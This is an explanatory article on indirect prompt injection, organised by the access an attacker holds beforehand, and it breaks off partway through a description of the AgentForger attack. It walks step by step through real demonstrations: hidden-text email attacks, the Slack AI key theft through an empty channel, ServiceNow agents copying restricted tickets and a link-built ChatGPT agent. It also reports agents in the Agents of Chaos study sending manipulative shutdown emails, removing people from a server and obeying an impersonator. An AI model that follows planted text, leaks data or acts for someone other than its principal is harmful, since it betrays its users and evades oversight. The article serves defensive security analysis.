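# Prompt injection by attackers who already have an account, a membership or a relationship

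## What an attacker needs before planting instructions for an AI agent

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, intending the agent to obey them. The content can be a web page, an email, a shared document or a comment on a software project. The attacker must be able to write it somewhere the victim's agent will look. Some of those places are open to everybody, while others are open only to account holders, business contacts or employees. A foothold is any account, membership, stolen login or relationship that the attacker has before the injection begins. Attacks that look alike can need very different footholds.

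### Agents, context and a morning inbox

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of state over several turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes things through tools or messages to other agents. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or runs a command.

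At each step the model works from its context, which is all the text it receives as input. The context usually holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the software combines the page's text with the user's request and gives both to the model, as Microsoft (2025) explains in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The model cannot reliably tell which text is the request and which is the material to summarize. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that this is because models only ever predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and do not distinguish internally between data and instructions.

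Suppose Dana, who works in a company's finance department, asks her assistant every morning to summarize her inbox. The assistant has permission to search her mail and files and to send messages from her address. Overnight, somebody sends her what looks like a notice about office parking. Below the notice, white text on a white background instructs the assistant to find the latest draft of the annual accounts and forward it to an outside address. Dana doesn't open the email, but the assistant fetches it with the rest of her new mail, and the hidden instructions enter its context. If the model treats them as part of its task, it finds the draft, sends it, and then gives Dana a good summary of her mail.

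The attack fails if the assistant never fetches that email, the model ignores the hidden sentences, or the surrounding software blocks the file from being sent. Even an injection that works may do no damage. Microsoft counts one as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user never intended, because all text in a model's context is put there to influence the output.

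### The confused deputy

The sender of the parking notice had no permission to open Dana's files, but her assistant did. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write its debugging output. Tymshare had separately given the compiler permission to write in the compiler's home directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. When a customer named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. The customer's own permissions would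 not have allowed this. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to keep them apart.

An agent under indirect prompt injection uses the victim's permissions to follow the attacker's words in much the same way. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says that the agent has the authority, but nobody authorized this use of it. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out a difference from Hardy's compiler, where it was unclear whom the deputy was serving. Dana's assistant plainly serves Dana, but it is unclear what she meant when she asked it to deal with her email, since email is full of requests.

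That difference affects how the problem can be fixed. Hardy's solution was for the customer to give the compiler a single object, called a capability, that identified the file and carried permission to write to it. The compiler could then no longer use the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. David C sees no equivalent fix for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable", and advises designers to limit what a confused agent can do.

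Some researchers use the term "confused deputy" more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it for cases where an agent's own logged-in user asks for something they have no right to see, such as every employee's salary, and the agent fetches it with its own higher permissions. Nobody has planted anything in these cases. The wider sense is the useful one for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's words reach an agent that works for somebody else.

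### The scale of footholds

The footholds below run roughly from the easiest for a stranger to get to the hardest.

| Foothold | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| None | A stranger publishes a web page that an agent later opens during a search |
| Free public account | Someone signs up to the code-hosting site GitHub and reports a bug in a public project |
| Relationship that invites messages | A job applicant uploads a CV, which the employer's agent reads |
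| Guest | A freelance designer joins one channel of a client's chat workspace |
| Full member | A colleague edits the team's planning document |
| Stolen member account | A thief signs in with an employee's password and posts under that employee's name |
| Administrator | An IT manager edits the instructions that every employee's assistant loads |

Strangers, holders of free public accounts and business contacts are outsiders, because none of them has an account in the victim's workspace. Full members, administrators and thieves using a member's account are insiders, because the category depends on the account rather than the person using it. Guests can access only part of the workspace, such as one channel or folder, so they are best counted separately from full members.

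The ranking reflects how hard each kind of access is for an outsider to get. A resentful employee already has full membership. A stolen account may allow no more than any colleague's account does, and it ranks higher only because the attacker has to steal it first.

An attacker with little access can still do a lot of damage. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an attacker who can put up a website but can't access the user's computer. The agent fetches the page, mistakes hidden text for an instruction and deletes the user's files. The job applicant in the table, who needs a vacancy to apply for but no password, comes from David C's example of a CV with hidden instructions for a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate.

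Researchers sometimes use a bigger foothold than their attack requires. The minimum foothold is the least prior access with which the attack would still work. If a researcher emails the victim from a colleague's account, but the agent would have treated a stranger's email the same way, the minimum foothold is no prior access.

Standard severity scores record little of this. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), a widely used scheme for rating software flaws, rates the privileges an attacker must already have as none, low or high. Accounts that people can open for themselves generally do not count. On a plain reading, the stranger, the GitHub user and the job applicant would all be rated "none", the guest, the colleague and the thief mostly "low", and the administrator "high". The rating does not cover how an attacker got a login, so it does not distinguish a guest's account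 from one opened with a stolen password.

### Four advantages in one word

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them, and its examples include vendors and repair staff. This broad definition suits a company setting up a security program, but for prompt injection it groups together four advantages that an attacker can hold separately: permission to write where the agent reads, knowledge of the victim's work, a trusted source label, and permission to read places where stolen data can be left.

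The only permission an attacker always needs is permission to write. Employees can write in many places, and a message in a public channel was enough to start a well-known attack on Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace chat service Slack. Outsiders often have write permission too. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reviews a GitHub attack in which the malicious instructions were in an issue, the site's term for a bug report or request, in a public project. The issue looked like any other, and a developer asked an agent to deal with it.

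Knowledge of the user's work helps an attacker write instructions that pass for part of the job. A colleague of Dana's knows when she closes the books, what she calls her files and whose invoices she is expecting. An experiment by Chang and colleagues gives some idea of how much such knowledge might help. They took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, and had a language model rewrite each one so that it concerned the user's own task, waited for a stated condition and changed only the content of the agent's actions, adding no new ones. Against an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna with no extra defense, none of the original attacks achieved the attacker's goal, while seven of the 40 rewritten versions (17.5%) did.

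That result is only suggestive. The researchers picked this model partly because it had resisted all 40 originals, so the baseline was zero by design. They also changed three properties at once, and the rewriting could alter the user's task as well as the attack. Still, an attacker needs some idea of the task to write an attack that fits it, and a colleague is more likely than a stranger to have that knowledge. A former employee may still have it long after losing the account. Someone who has just stolen an account lacks it, at least until they have read through the mailbox.

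Some defenses depend on source labels, which a system uses to mark content as trusted or untrusted according to where it came from. Chang and colleagues describe two emails, much like Dana's parking notice, that carry the same malicious instruction. An agent reads both while summarizing an inbox. The system marks the email from outside the organization as untrusted and the one from an employee as trusted.

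An attacker can get the trusted label without an account in the user's workspace. Chang and colleagues also describe an attack through a skill, a packaged set of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a procedure. The attacker took a legitimate skill on security practices and added commands in invisible characters. Once installed, the skill counted as a trusted resource, and the agent loaded the hidden commands along with the visible ones.

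An attacker also needs a way to collect the stolen data. An outsider usually needs it to leave the organization, and Microsoft lists several routes: an image whose web address contains the stolen text, which the victim's browser sends to the attacker when it loads the image; a link that does the same when the victim clicks it; or a tool that can publish data. Companies can block some of these routes, as Microsoft did with the image route in its own products after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported it. An insider may not need any of them, because the agent can paste the data into a document or channel inside the company that the insider already has the right to open.

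Outsiders sometimes have what they need here too. In the GitHub attack, the agent copied information from the developer's private projects into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public one, where anyone could read it. The attacker had no trusted label and needed no inside knowledge, because a free account was enough to plant the instructions and collect the results.

### Added harm

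Added harm is what the attacker gains through the agent beyond what the foothold already allowed. Suppose a colleague of Dana's can open the department's budget folder. If his planted instructions make Dana's assistant copy the budget into a shared channel, he gets only a file he could already open. If they make it copy the salary list, which only Dana and her manager can open, he gets information he couldn't reach before. The foothold is the same in both cases, and the agent may be just as likely to follow the instructions.

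Software companies have long received reports of attacks that require the access they are supposed to provide. Raymond Chen, a Windows developer at Microsoft, discusses such reports in posts titled *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*. A 2026 post describes a report that an attacker could switch off security features by changing certain settings. Only an administrator can change those settings, so Chen compares the report to a complaint that a locked door opens from the inside. A 2013 post under the same title is closer to prompt injection because it involves planting something for a machine to find. A file with a particular name in a particular directory would later crash the computer. Microsoft agreed to fix the bug but did not class it as a security vulnerability, because only administrators could write to that directory.

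Under FIRST's scoring rules, likewise, only increased access or other new damage counts as impact. If an attacker could already read the data and the exploit also lets them change it, the analyst scores the loss of integrity and rates the confidentiality impact "none".

This objection doesn't apply to every insider attack. Chen's attackers are administrators, who already control the machine, but an ordinary member controls only one account. By manipulating Dana's assistant, that member could reach whatever Dana can and act in her name. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into sending phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. A malicious colleague could already send a bad link under his own name, but the assistant would let him send it under Dana's.

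David C relays a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A malicious colleague would gain almost nothing from an agent that strictly followed this rule, because his planted text could only make the agent do what he could have done himself. But the agent would also lose access to Dana's private files as soon as it read a message from someone else, and those files are a good part of the reason she has an assistant.

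Vendors' severity ratings account more readily for the harm an attack adds than for the access an attacker needs beforehand. Microsoft's severity table for AI vulnerabilities rates a prompt injection "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on another user's behalf, without any click from the victim. If the victim has to click or do more, the rating falls to "important". The words "another user" exclude an employee who uses an injection only to get his own files. The table has no separate criterion for the attacker's prior access, which can affect the rating only through a general allowance for ease of exploitation. An attack that any stranger could carry out may well get the same rating as one that only a colleague could.

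## Colleagues and guests in shared workspaces

In August 2024 PromptArmor, a company that monitors the AI features in other firms' products, told Slack that one employee could use Slack AI to obtain another employee's private messages. Slack first replied that the assistant was behaving as intended. It issued a patch six days after the report and stressed in a public statement that an attacker would have needed an account in the victim's workspace.

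### The empty channel

Members of a Slack workspace can open and search any public channel without joining it. A private channel is visible only to the people in it. Slack AI answered questions in ordinary language by searching the public channels and any private channels the user belonged to, then giving the results to a language model.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* follows an API key, a string of characters that works like a password between programs, from a private note to the attacker's server:

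1. A developer saves the key in a private channel that has no other members.
2. The attacker, who belongs to the same workspace, creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts a message there. The message looks like an entry for the same key. It tells the model to answer with an error notice and a link for logging in again, and to write the real key into the link's address.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search returns both the private note and the attacker's message, and both enter the model's context.
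4. The model follows the attacker's message and shows the developer the error notice with the link.
5. The developer clicks. The browser sends the whole address, key included, to the attacker's server, where the attacker finds it in the logs.

The attacker obtained a key from a private channel he couldn't open. He had to guess what someone would ask about, though he didn't need to know what the channel contained. In the demonstration, his message named the service that the key belonged to. PromptArmor suspected that a vaguer message would also work, because the developer's question also retrieved messages about other keys, but it demonstrated only the specific one. The key left Slack only if the developer asked the question and then clicked the link.

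Having no other members in the channel helped to hide the attacker's message. Other people in the workspace would see the channel only if they searched for it, and the attack worked on people who had never joined it. The assistant's answer cited only the developer's own private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results, so the theft would have been hard to trace from the answer.

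PromptArmor also planted a message that made the assistant show a phishing link when someone asked for a summary of their manager's messages. This version took no private data. The answer cited the attacker's channel this time, so PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly due to chance.

### What Slack disputed

On August 19 Slack told PromptArmor that its evidence was insufficient. Slack wrote that the information in the first video came from a public channel and that every member can search public channels, which it called "intended behavior." PromptArmor published its findings the next day.

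Slack's reply explained who may read a public channel, which nobody had questioned. Slack seems to have thought the video showed a search returning public information. PromptArmor's complaint was that public text could make a model leak private text when it read the two together. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand "the nature and severity of this problem". He saw the API key as only an example. Attackers had several ways to get text into a workspace, and the assistant could write all kinds of private details into a link.

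Slack (2024) announced on August 21 that it had deployed a patch the day before and had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. It said that someone "with an existing account in the same Slack workspace" could have phished users for certain data under "very limited and specific circumstances". Slack did not explain what the patch changed. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* likewise reported that both demonstrations required access to the victim's workspace, a new public channel and a click.

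Slack was right that the attacker needed an account in the same workspace, but describing the attack as phishing understates the key theft. An ordinary phisher has to persuade the victim to type in a secret, whereas here the assistant had already put the secret into the link, and the victim only had to click on what looked like a routine login prompt. Needing an account also isn't much of a restriction from the victim's point of view, since in a workspace with 10,000 members, any of the other 9,999 could have carried out this attack on a given developer.

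PromptArmor also proposed an attack that would not require an account. Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files on August 14, the day PromptArmor sent its report. An outsider could hide instructions in a PDF, for example in white text, and wait for an employee to download the file and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change and never tried this, although it thought success "highly likely" given Slack AI's earlier behavior. SC Media asked Salesforce, which owns Slack, about the danger from files and got no answer. The published demonstrations therefore cover only attacks by members, though an attack by an outsider is plausible.

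### A ticket that copies other tickets

An attack on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for help desks and other internal work, did not need the victim to click a malicious link. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security software for such platforms, described the attack in an article, and The Hacker News (2025) reported it that November.

ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist, contains agents that each do one kind of job and can call on one another. If an agent can't finish a task, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another agent on the same team that can help. Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarized incident tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.

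He then created a low-privileged account that could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. From that account he filed a ticket, and in its description field he told any agent reading it that it could finish its task only by fetching the description of a different ticket and copying it into this one. He added that the agent could look for other agents if it couldn't do this itself. When the administrator set an agent to work on the ticket, the agents copied the text across. The low-privileged user then opened his own ticket and read text he didn't have permission to see. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

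The attacker planted the instructions in their own ticket and collected the result there, so nothing had to leave the company. In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to the malicious user, which would take an attacker from near the bottom of the scale of footholds to the top. Where the system could send email, he also got agents to send the contents of records to an outside address.

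The attack works because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of the person who starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text the agents read. This is the reverse of the rule that David C relayed.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. Costello told The Hacker News that he found it alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behavior under certain default settings. AppOmni lists three conditions that ServiceNow's defaults satisfy: the language model supports searching for other agents, agents in the same channel automatically form a team, and other agents can discover every newly published agent.

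Besides those defaults, the attack requires the agents' tools to run without a person approving each action, which AppOmni does not list among the defaults. One setting that forces all of an agent's tools to run unsupervised is off by default. Costello's warning that organizations which don't examine their configurations are "likely already at risk" therefore goes further than his demonstration supports. AppOmni does not say how many customers meet all the conditions for the attack, and it sells a product, AgentGuard, for detecting attacks of this kind. The demonstration does show that an attacker can start from an account that can file a ticket but has no right to read anyone else's.

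### Who can write in Slack now

Slack's assistant can do more today than it could in 2024. Slack describes Slackbot as a personal agent that can look at a member's calendar, search the web, carry out multi-step tasks and take actions in Salesforce. All members can use it by default. Like Slack AI before it, Slackbot can draw on all the public information in the workspace and any private information that the person asking can see. Stanford University IT tells its users that Slack AI covers all public channels, "even those you haven't joined". Slack's chief marketing officer presents this as an advantage in ITPro's *The AI-enabled Slackbot is now generally available*: "I'm not reading those channels most days, but Slackbot is." An attacker who posts in an empty channel relies on this same access, because no person reads the messages there.

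People who are not full members can also put text in front of a workspace's AI assistant. Salesforce's *Explore Workspace-Level Non-Administrative Account Types* and Slack's page on guest roles describe the account types. Slack's guide to invitations covers Slack Connect, which joins channels across companies.

| Who | Where they can post | Who lets them in |
|---|---|---|
| Full member | Any public channel, including ones they create; their private channels; direct messages | The organization |
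| Multi-channel guest | Several channels; direct messages with people in them | An administrator for public channels; members can add them to private ones |
| Single-channel guest | One channel; direct messages with people in it | An administrator |
| Employee of another company, through Slack Connect | Shared channels, but never the general channel | Someone with permission to invite; in some channels, the other company's own staff |
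| Invited person who has not yet signed in | The conversation that an email notification came from, by replying to the email | A member who mentions or messages them |

People in the last row have no active account yet, but their email replies appear in Slack as messages. They are easy to leave off a list of who can write in a workspace.

Slack's AI assistant answers a user's questions from public channels and from the private channels and direct messages that the user belongs to, according to Slack's guide to its AI features. Suppose a client's administrator adds a freelance designer to one channel. Every full member's assistant can read the designer's messages if the channel is public, but only the channel members' assistants can if it is private. A direct message from the designer reaches only the recipient's assistant. The guide makes no exception for text by guests or people at other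 companies, so the assistant presumably reads that text like any other.

A guest couldn't have opened the empty public channel used in the 2024 attack, because guests can neither create public channels nor join them at will, according to Slack's table of permissions. But the channel's emptiness only kept the message out of sight. A guest in a busy public channel could have posted the same words there and hoped that nobody would pay attention to them. PromptArmor didn't test this. If it would have worked, the attack required only a guest account, and Slack's phrase "existing account" covered more people than a reader might assume.

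Files could make prompt injection easier for a guest. Slack's AI search uses most types of uploaded file unless an administrator restricts it. A guest can upload a poisoned PDF directly, while an outsider has to wait for an employee to bring it into the workspace. White text in a long document is also harder for colleagues to spot than a strange message.

With Slack Connect, up to 250 organizations can share a channel, and all of them can post messages, share files and read its history. The inviting company can let the invited company add more of its own people, in which case the inviting company no longer chooses everyone who can write there. Each company also decides whether the channel is public or private in its own workspace. If Dana's employer makes it public, a search by Dana's assistant can return a message from a supplier's employee, even if Dana has never opened the channel.

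Messages can also remain after their author loses access. According to Slack's guide for developers, when the host company stops sharing a channel, each side keeps the earlier messages. Moving a guest to another channel doesn't end direct conversations the guest already started. A company that cuts off a supplier stops new messages, but any planted instructions may still be in the history that its assistants search.

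People using Slack can tell guests and outsiders from colleagues by a small shape next to the name. Slack warns developers that no single property marks a user as external, so an app has to combine two pieces of information, one of them the user's workspace. Developers can label messages by source, but if they overlook this step, their app will treat a supplier's message like a colleague's. Slack also advises developers to make their apps reveal less in shared channels and ask for confirmation before giving internal data to an outside partner. That advice matters for injection because when an agent replies in a shared channel, everyone there, including the person who planted the instructions, can see the reply.

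Slack now has protections called the Slack AI Guardrails. They include filtering web addresses to prevent phishing, which is relevant to the link in the 2024 attack, and assembling the model's context in ways that aim "to reduce the risk of prompt injection". A separate content filter, on by default, is meant to block prompt attacks, among other things. Administrators can switch it off without disabling the other guardrails. Slackbot also asks the user to confirm before it adds anything to a shared canvas, a type of Slack document. Slack publishes no figures on how often these measures stop planted text, so it is hard to say whether the 2024 attack would work today.

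Slack's firmest promise is that its AI searches never return anything that an ordinary search by the same member would not. PromptArmor's attack would not have broken that promise, because the developer was allowed to see both the private note and the public message.

Anthropic's Claude Tag, a Slack agent in public beta, has a narrower design. It reads only the channels that a workspace member has added it to and direct messages from users who have linked their own accounts. Installing it does not add it to any channel, so it would not read an empty channel until a member added it, although that member could be the attacker.

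### Six agents and twenty researchers

PromptArmor and AppOmni each staged a demonstration in which they played both attacker and victim. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to try to break six working agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat, email, memory and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, and they talked to people and to one another on two Discord servers. They could run commands without restriction and rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

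The study sorts people by their authority over an agent. An owner sets the agent up, controls the environment it runs in and can change or withdraw its permissions. Everyone else who interacts with it is a non-owner, whether an insider, a guest or a stranger. A non-owner could be a member of the lab on the same Discord server or someone with no connection to the lab. Some attacks came by chat and others by email. In a company, Dana's closest colleague and an unknown correspondent would both be non-owners of Dana's assistant.

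In the case closest to indirect prompt injection, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash kept influencing it through a document. While chatting with Ash, the researcher proposed that they write a "constitution" together, a set of rules for running the Discord channel. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could keep editing it.

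The researcher then added "holidays" to the constitution, with rules for how agents should behave on each. On one, a security test day, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. After a reminder to check what day it was, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. Another holiday allowed agents to send professional emails on request without permission. The researcher also added a table of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the server, including researchers on the project. Ash also shared the link to the constitution with other agents without being asked.

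The attack required two kinds of access. The researcher had to be able to talk to Ash to get the link into its memory. After that, the researcher could change the rules by editing the GitHub page, and the owner could not have revoked that right by removing the researcher from Discord. The researcher still prompted Ash by chat to act on the holidays and the bans, so the study shows lasting influence over what Ash did when prompted, but not that an edit alone would have made it act.

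Other attacks involved no planted text. A non-owner got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the requester, and then the contents of nine of them. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number that appeared in an email, but forwarded the whole email, number included, when asked to. These are direct requests from the wrong person, and they resemble indirect injection only in that the agent had no reliable way to connect what it read with what the author was entitled to.

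Identity was a weak point for the same reason. One researcher changed their own Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the impersonation in the channel where they had already been talking, because the account's underlying ID had stayed the same. But Ash accepted the name in a new private channel, where it had no earlier conversation to compare. It then followed the researcher's orders to delete its own memory and configuration files and hand over administrative access.

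Many attempts failed. An agent refused to publish a disguised message meant to spread instructions to other agents, ignored commands written inside an image, and rejected more than 14 variations on fake authority tags. When a researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claiming to be their owner and to have lost control of his accounts, neither believed him. Their reasoning was poor, since they checked his claim by asking the Discord account he said he had lost.

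### What the cases can establish

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities and say they did not try to estimate failure rates. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim such as "the agent takes orders only from its owner", and the paper describes several that refute this one. It also shows how an attack can unfold over several days of conversation, which a test with a single planted email would miss.

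The study doesn't show how often such attacks work. It presents eleven main cases, most of them failures by the agents, and five more in which the agents mostly resisted. These numbers don't give a success rate because the researchers did not record every failed attempt and chose the cases afterwards as illustrations. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

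For the same reasons, the study can't show whether insiders do better than outsiders. Non-owners differed in what they could reach, how well they knew the agents and how long they kept trying, and nobody ran the same attack from two different starting positions. The study also can't show how much the results depended on the model and how much on the circumstances. The constitution worked on Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, and the researchers report no equivalent attempt on the Claude agents. The owners had also given their agents far more freedom than a cautious company would. Shapira and colleagues describe the system as at an early stage of development.

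The same limits apply to the Slack AI and ServiceNow attacks. PromptArmor and Costello each showed that an attack could work, but neither reported the number of attempts or the success rate. The attacker's permissions are clear in both cases, unlike in *Agents of Chaos*. A reader can tell exactly what the account could do without the agent, which is the baseline for judging how much harm the agent added.

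### Whether members are already trusted

A vendor might answer that the organization has decided to trust its workspace members, so a member who misbehaves is a personnel problem rather than a software vulnerability. That answer is correct in cases like those of Raymond Chen's administrators, who could already do whatever their supposed attacks achieved.

Some of what happened in these cases did no significant harm. For example, one of the holidays in Ash's constitution had the agent speak in pirate jargon. If PromptArmor's planted message had only led Slack AI to repeat something from a public channel, the attacker would have gained nothing, and Slack's first reply would have been a full answer.

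The phishing link in PromptArmor's demonstration is a borderline case. It adds only modest harm, because a member can also send a phishing link without the assistant. Slack AI presented the link in reply to the victim's own question, without the attacker's name on the message. People are probably more willing to click on that than on a link in an unexpected message from a colleague, though PromptArmor didn't measure this.

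The argument fails for the stolen key, because the attacker had permission to read public channels but not the developer's private one. The gap between permission and access was even wider in ServiceNow, where the access rules explicitly barred the low-privileged user from the ticket whose contents he ended up reading. Ash's constitution let a non-owner have people removed from a server by an agent that had the power to remove them.

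The argument uses the word "trusted" too broadly. Organizations trust members only with particular things. They have private channels and restricted tickets because they don't want every member to read everything, and an attack that gets around those limits defeats their purpose. In the Slack and ServiceNow cases, the assistants opened only what the victim was allowed to open, but the attacker still gained access that the limits were meant to prevent.

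A better case for treating insider attacks as less urgent is that fewer people can carry them out, and those who can have jobs or contracts to lose. A ServiceNow ticket records who filed it. The message in the empty Slack channel also showed its author's name to anyone who found it, although the assistant's citation didn't show where it was. Fear of being caught probably deters many employees, and somewhat fewer guests, who have less at stake. That justifies ranking an insider attack below one that any stranger could carry out with the same result, but not leaving it out. The argument is also much weaker once a thief is using the account, because the name on the message is then somebody else's.

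## Compromised accounts and outsiders who become insiders

Suppose a thief gets the password of Marek, a salesman at Dana's company. The thief can now post in the public channels, edit the sales team's documents and email Dana from Marek's address. If Dana's assistant trusts mail from inside the organization, it will trust this email too. So far the thief can do everything a disloyal Marek could do.

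The thief knows less about Dana's work than Marek does, though, and can't wait months for a good moment as Marek can. The thief has to learn what Marek knows before Marek notices a strange message in his sent mail or the security team notices a login from the wrong country.

The time a thief has to use a stolen login varies widely. Criminals known as initial access brokers package stolen logins and sell them to ransomware groups, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report. Among ransomware victims whose credentials had leaked earlier, half had the leak in the 95 days before the attack, so a stolen login can evidently stay useful for weeks. The buyer may not have heard of the company or of Marek before.

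### Two ways to use a stolen account

An attacker who takes over someone's work account can use its AI assistant to find out what that person knows. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, demonstrated this on Microsoft's Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. From an account the attacker already controlled, his tool, LOLCopilot, used Copilot to find the victim's regular contacts and draft a message to each in the victim's style. The attacker could then add a malicious link. In another demonstration, Bargury got salary information from Copilot. He avoided triggering Microsoft's protections for sensitive files by telling Copilot not to cite the files it had used.

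These demonstrations no longer apply to the current product, but they show what a thief can do without any injection. The attacker typed instructions into Copilot's usual input box from an account entitled to give them, and Copilot could not detect who was typing. It returned only what the stolen account could already open, so the attacker gained no extra access. A Microsoft security manager told *Wired* at the time that such abuse carried much the same risks as other things attackers do after a compromise. That is fair with respect to access, but Bargury's attacker did in minutes what might otherwise have taken days of reading. The time saved matters more to a thief, who could lose the account at any moment, than to a disloyal employee.

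Marek's assistant can't open the salary list because Marek doesn't have access to it. To get the list, the thief has to influence the assistant of someone with more access, such as Dana. The thief could add hidden instructions to a planning document that both departments use and wait for Dana's assistant to read it. This is indirect prompt injection, which is less reliable than asking an assistant directly.

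One advantage of planted text over direct questions is that it remains after the company resets Marek's password. To remove it all, the company would have to check everything the account wrote while the thief controlled it.

A thief can also first ask Marek's assistant how the finance department works and then write instructions that fit Dana's routine. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, attacks rewritten to suit the user's task did better than generic ones, which gives some reason to think this tailoring would help. Bargury did something similar in his demonstration, but he tailored the messages to human readers.

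### How common stolen accounts are

Verizon's 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Of these, 13% began with abused credentials, down from 22% a year earlier, and 31% began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Part of the fall in credential abuse is due to Verizon now counting pretexting separately, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). In pretexting, an attacker invents a story to get information or access.

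The 13% covers only the first step of a breach. An attacker who gets in through a software flaw may steal a login afterwards, and could use it to plant text just as well. For prompt injection, the more useful figure is the share of breaches that involved credential abuse at any point. Passwork, a company that sells password managers, reports from the same edition that this share was 39%.

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, which Ho and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019, is the baseline study of lateral phishing. In this attack, phishing emails are sent from a hijacked account inside an organization, often to the owner's colleagues. The researchers examined 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations, all customers of the security company Barracuda Networks, and found 154 hijacked accounts that had sent phishing emails.

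| What happened | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's first step was to abuse credentials | 13% | Confirmed breaches in Verizon's 2026 report |
| Attacker abused credentials at any stage | 39% | The same breaches |
| Someone misused access they legitimately had | 3% | The same breaches |
| At least one hijacked account sent phishing within seven months | 14% | Organizations that Ho and colleagues sampled at random |
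| Attacker went on to hijack at least one more employee's account | About 11% | Attackers in the same study who sent lateral phishing |

Verizon's percentages are shares of breaches, so Dana's employer can't use them to estimate how likely it is to have a stolen account this year. They also cover credentials of every kind, including logins to servers and remote-access systems that may not let anyone post in a chat channel. The 14% is a share of organizations, which is closer to what a company would want to know. But its data are from 2018, before companies had AI assistants reading their mail, and it leaves out stolen accounts that sent no phishing and any phishing the researchers' detector missed.

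In Verizon's data, 39% of breaches involved abused credentials and 3% involved privilege misuse, the category for people who abuse access they legitimately have. (Passwork also reports that 12% of breaches involved internal actors, but Verizon includes people who made honest mistakes in that group.) Disloyal employees may be harder to catch than credential thieves, so the true ratio could well be lower than 13 to 1. Even so, a company that thinks of insider injection only in terms of whether it trusts its staff is probably worrying about the less common case.

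Ho and colleagues also found that attackers made little use of what they could read in a hijacked mailbox. Only about 7% of the incidents had messages tailored to the organization, and most relied on stock lures such as a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Tailoring messages took work in 2018, but an assistant that can summarize a mailbox on request removes most of that work, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to what attackers will do now.

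The breach data show that attackers often have logins, some of which would let them plant text. No comparable figure exists for how often attackers use stolen accounts for prompt injection.

### An agent made from a link

An outsider can also reach an insider's position without stealing a password. In July 2026 Zenity published an attack it called AgentForger, on a feature of ChatGPT called Workspace Agents. Employees use the feature to build agents that work across their email, chat and files, and can set them to run on a schedule. They describe the agent they want to a builder, itself an AI system, which then sets it up. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes how an attacker could do this in an employee's name:

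1. The attacker sends the employee a link to the real ChatGPT website. The web address contains instructions for the builder.
2. The employee, who is already logged in, clicks. The page opens the builder and submits the instructions automatically, as if the employee had typed them.
3. The builder creates an agent and attaches the apps that the employee connected to ChatGPT in the past. The employee has already authorized these apps, so no new consent screen appears.
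4. The builder switches off the approval step for Outlook. By default, an agent has to ask before it sends mail or makes other changes.
5. The builder publishes the agent, schedules it to wake every five minutes and starts a preview. The preview is not a dry run, so the agent immediately starts acting on the employee's real accounts.

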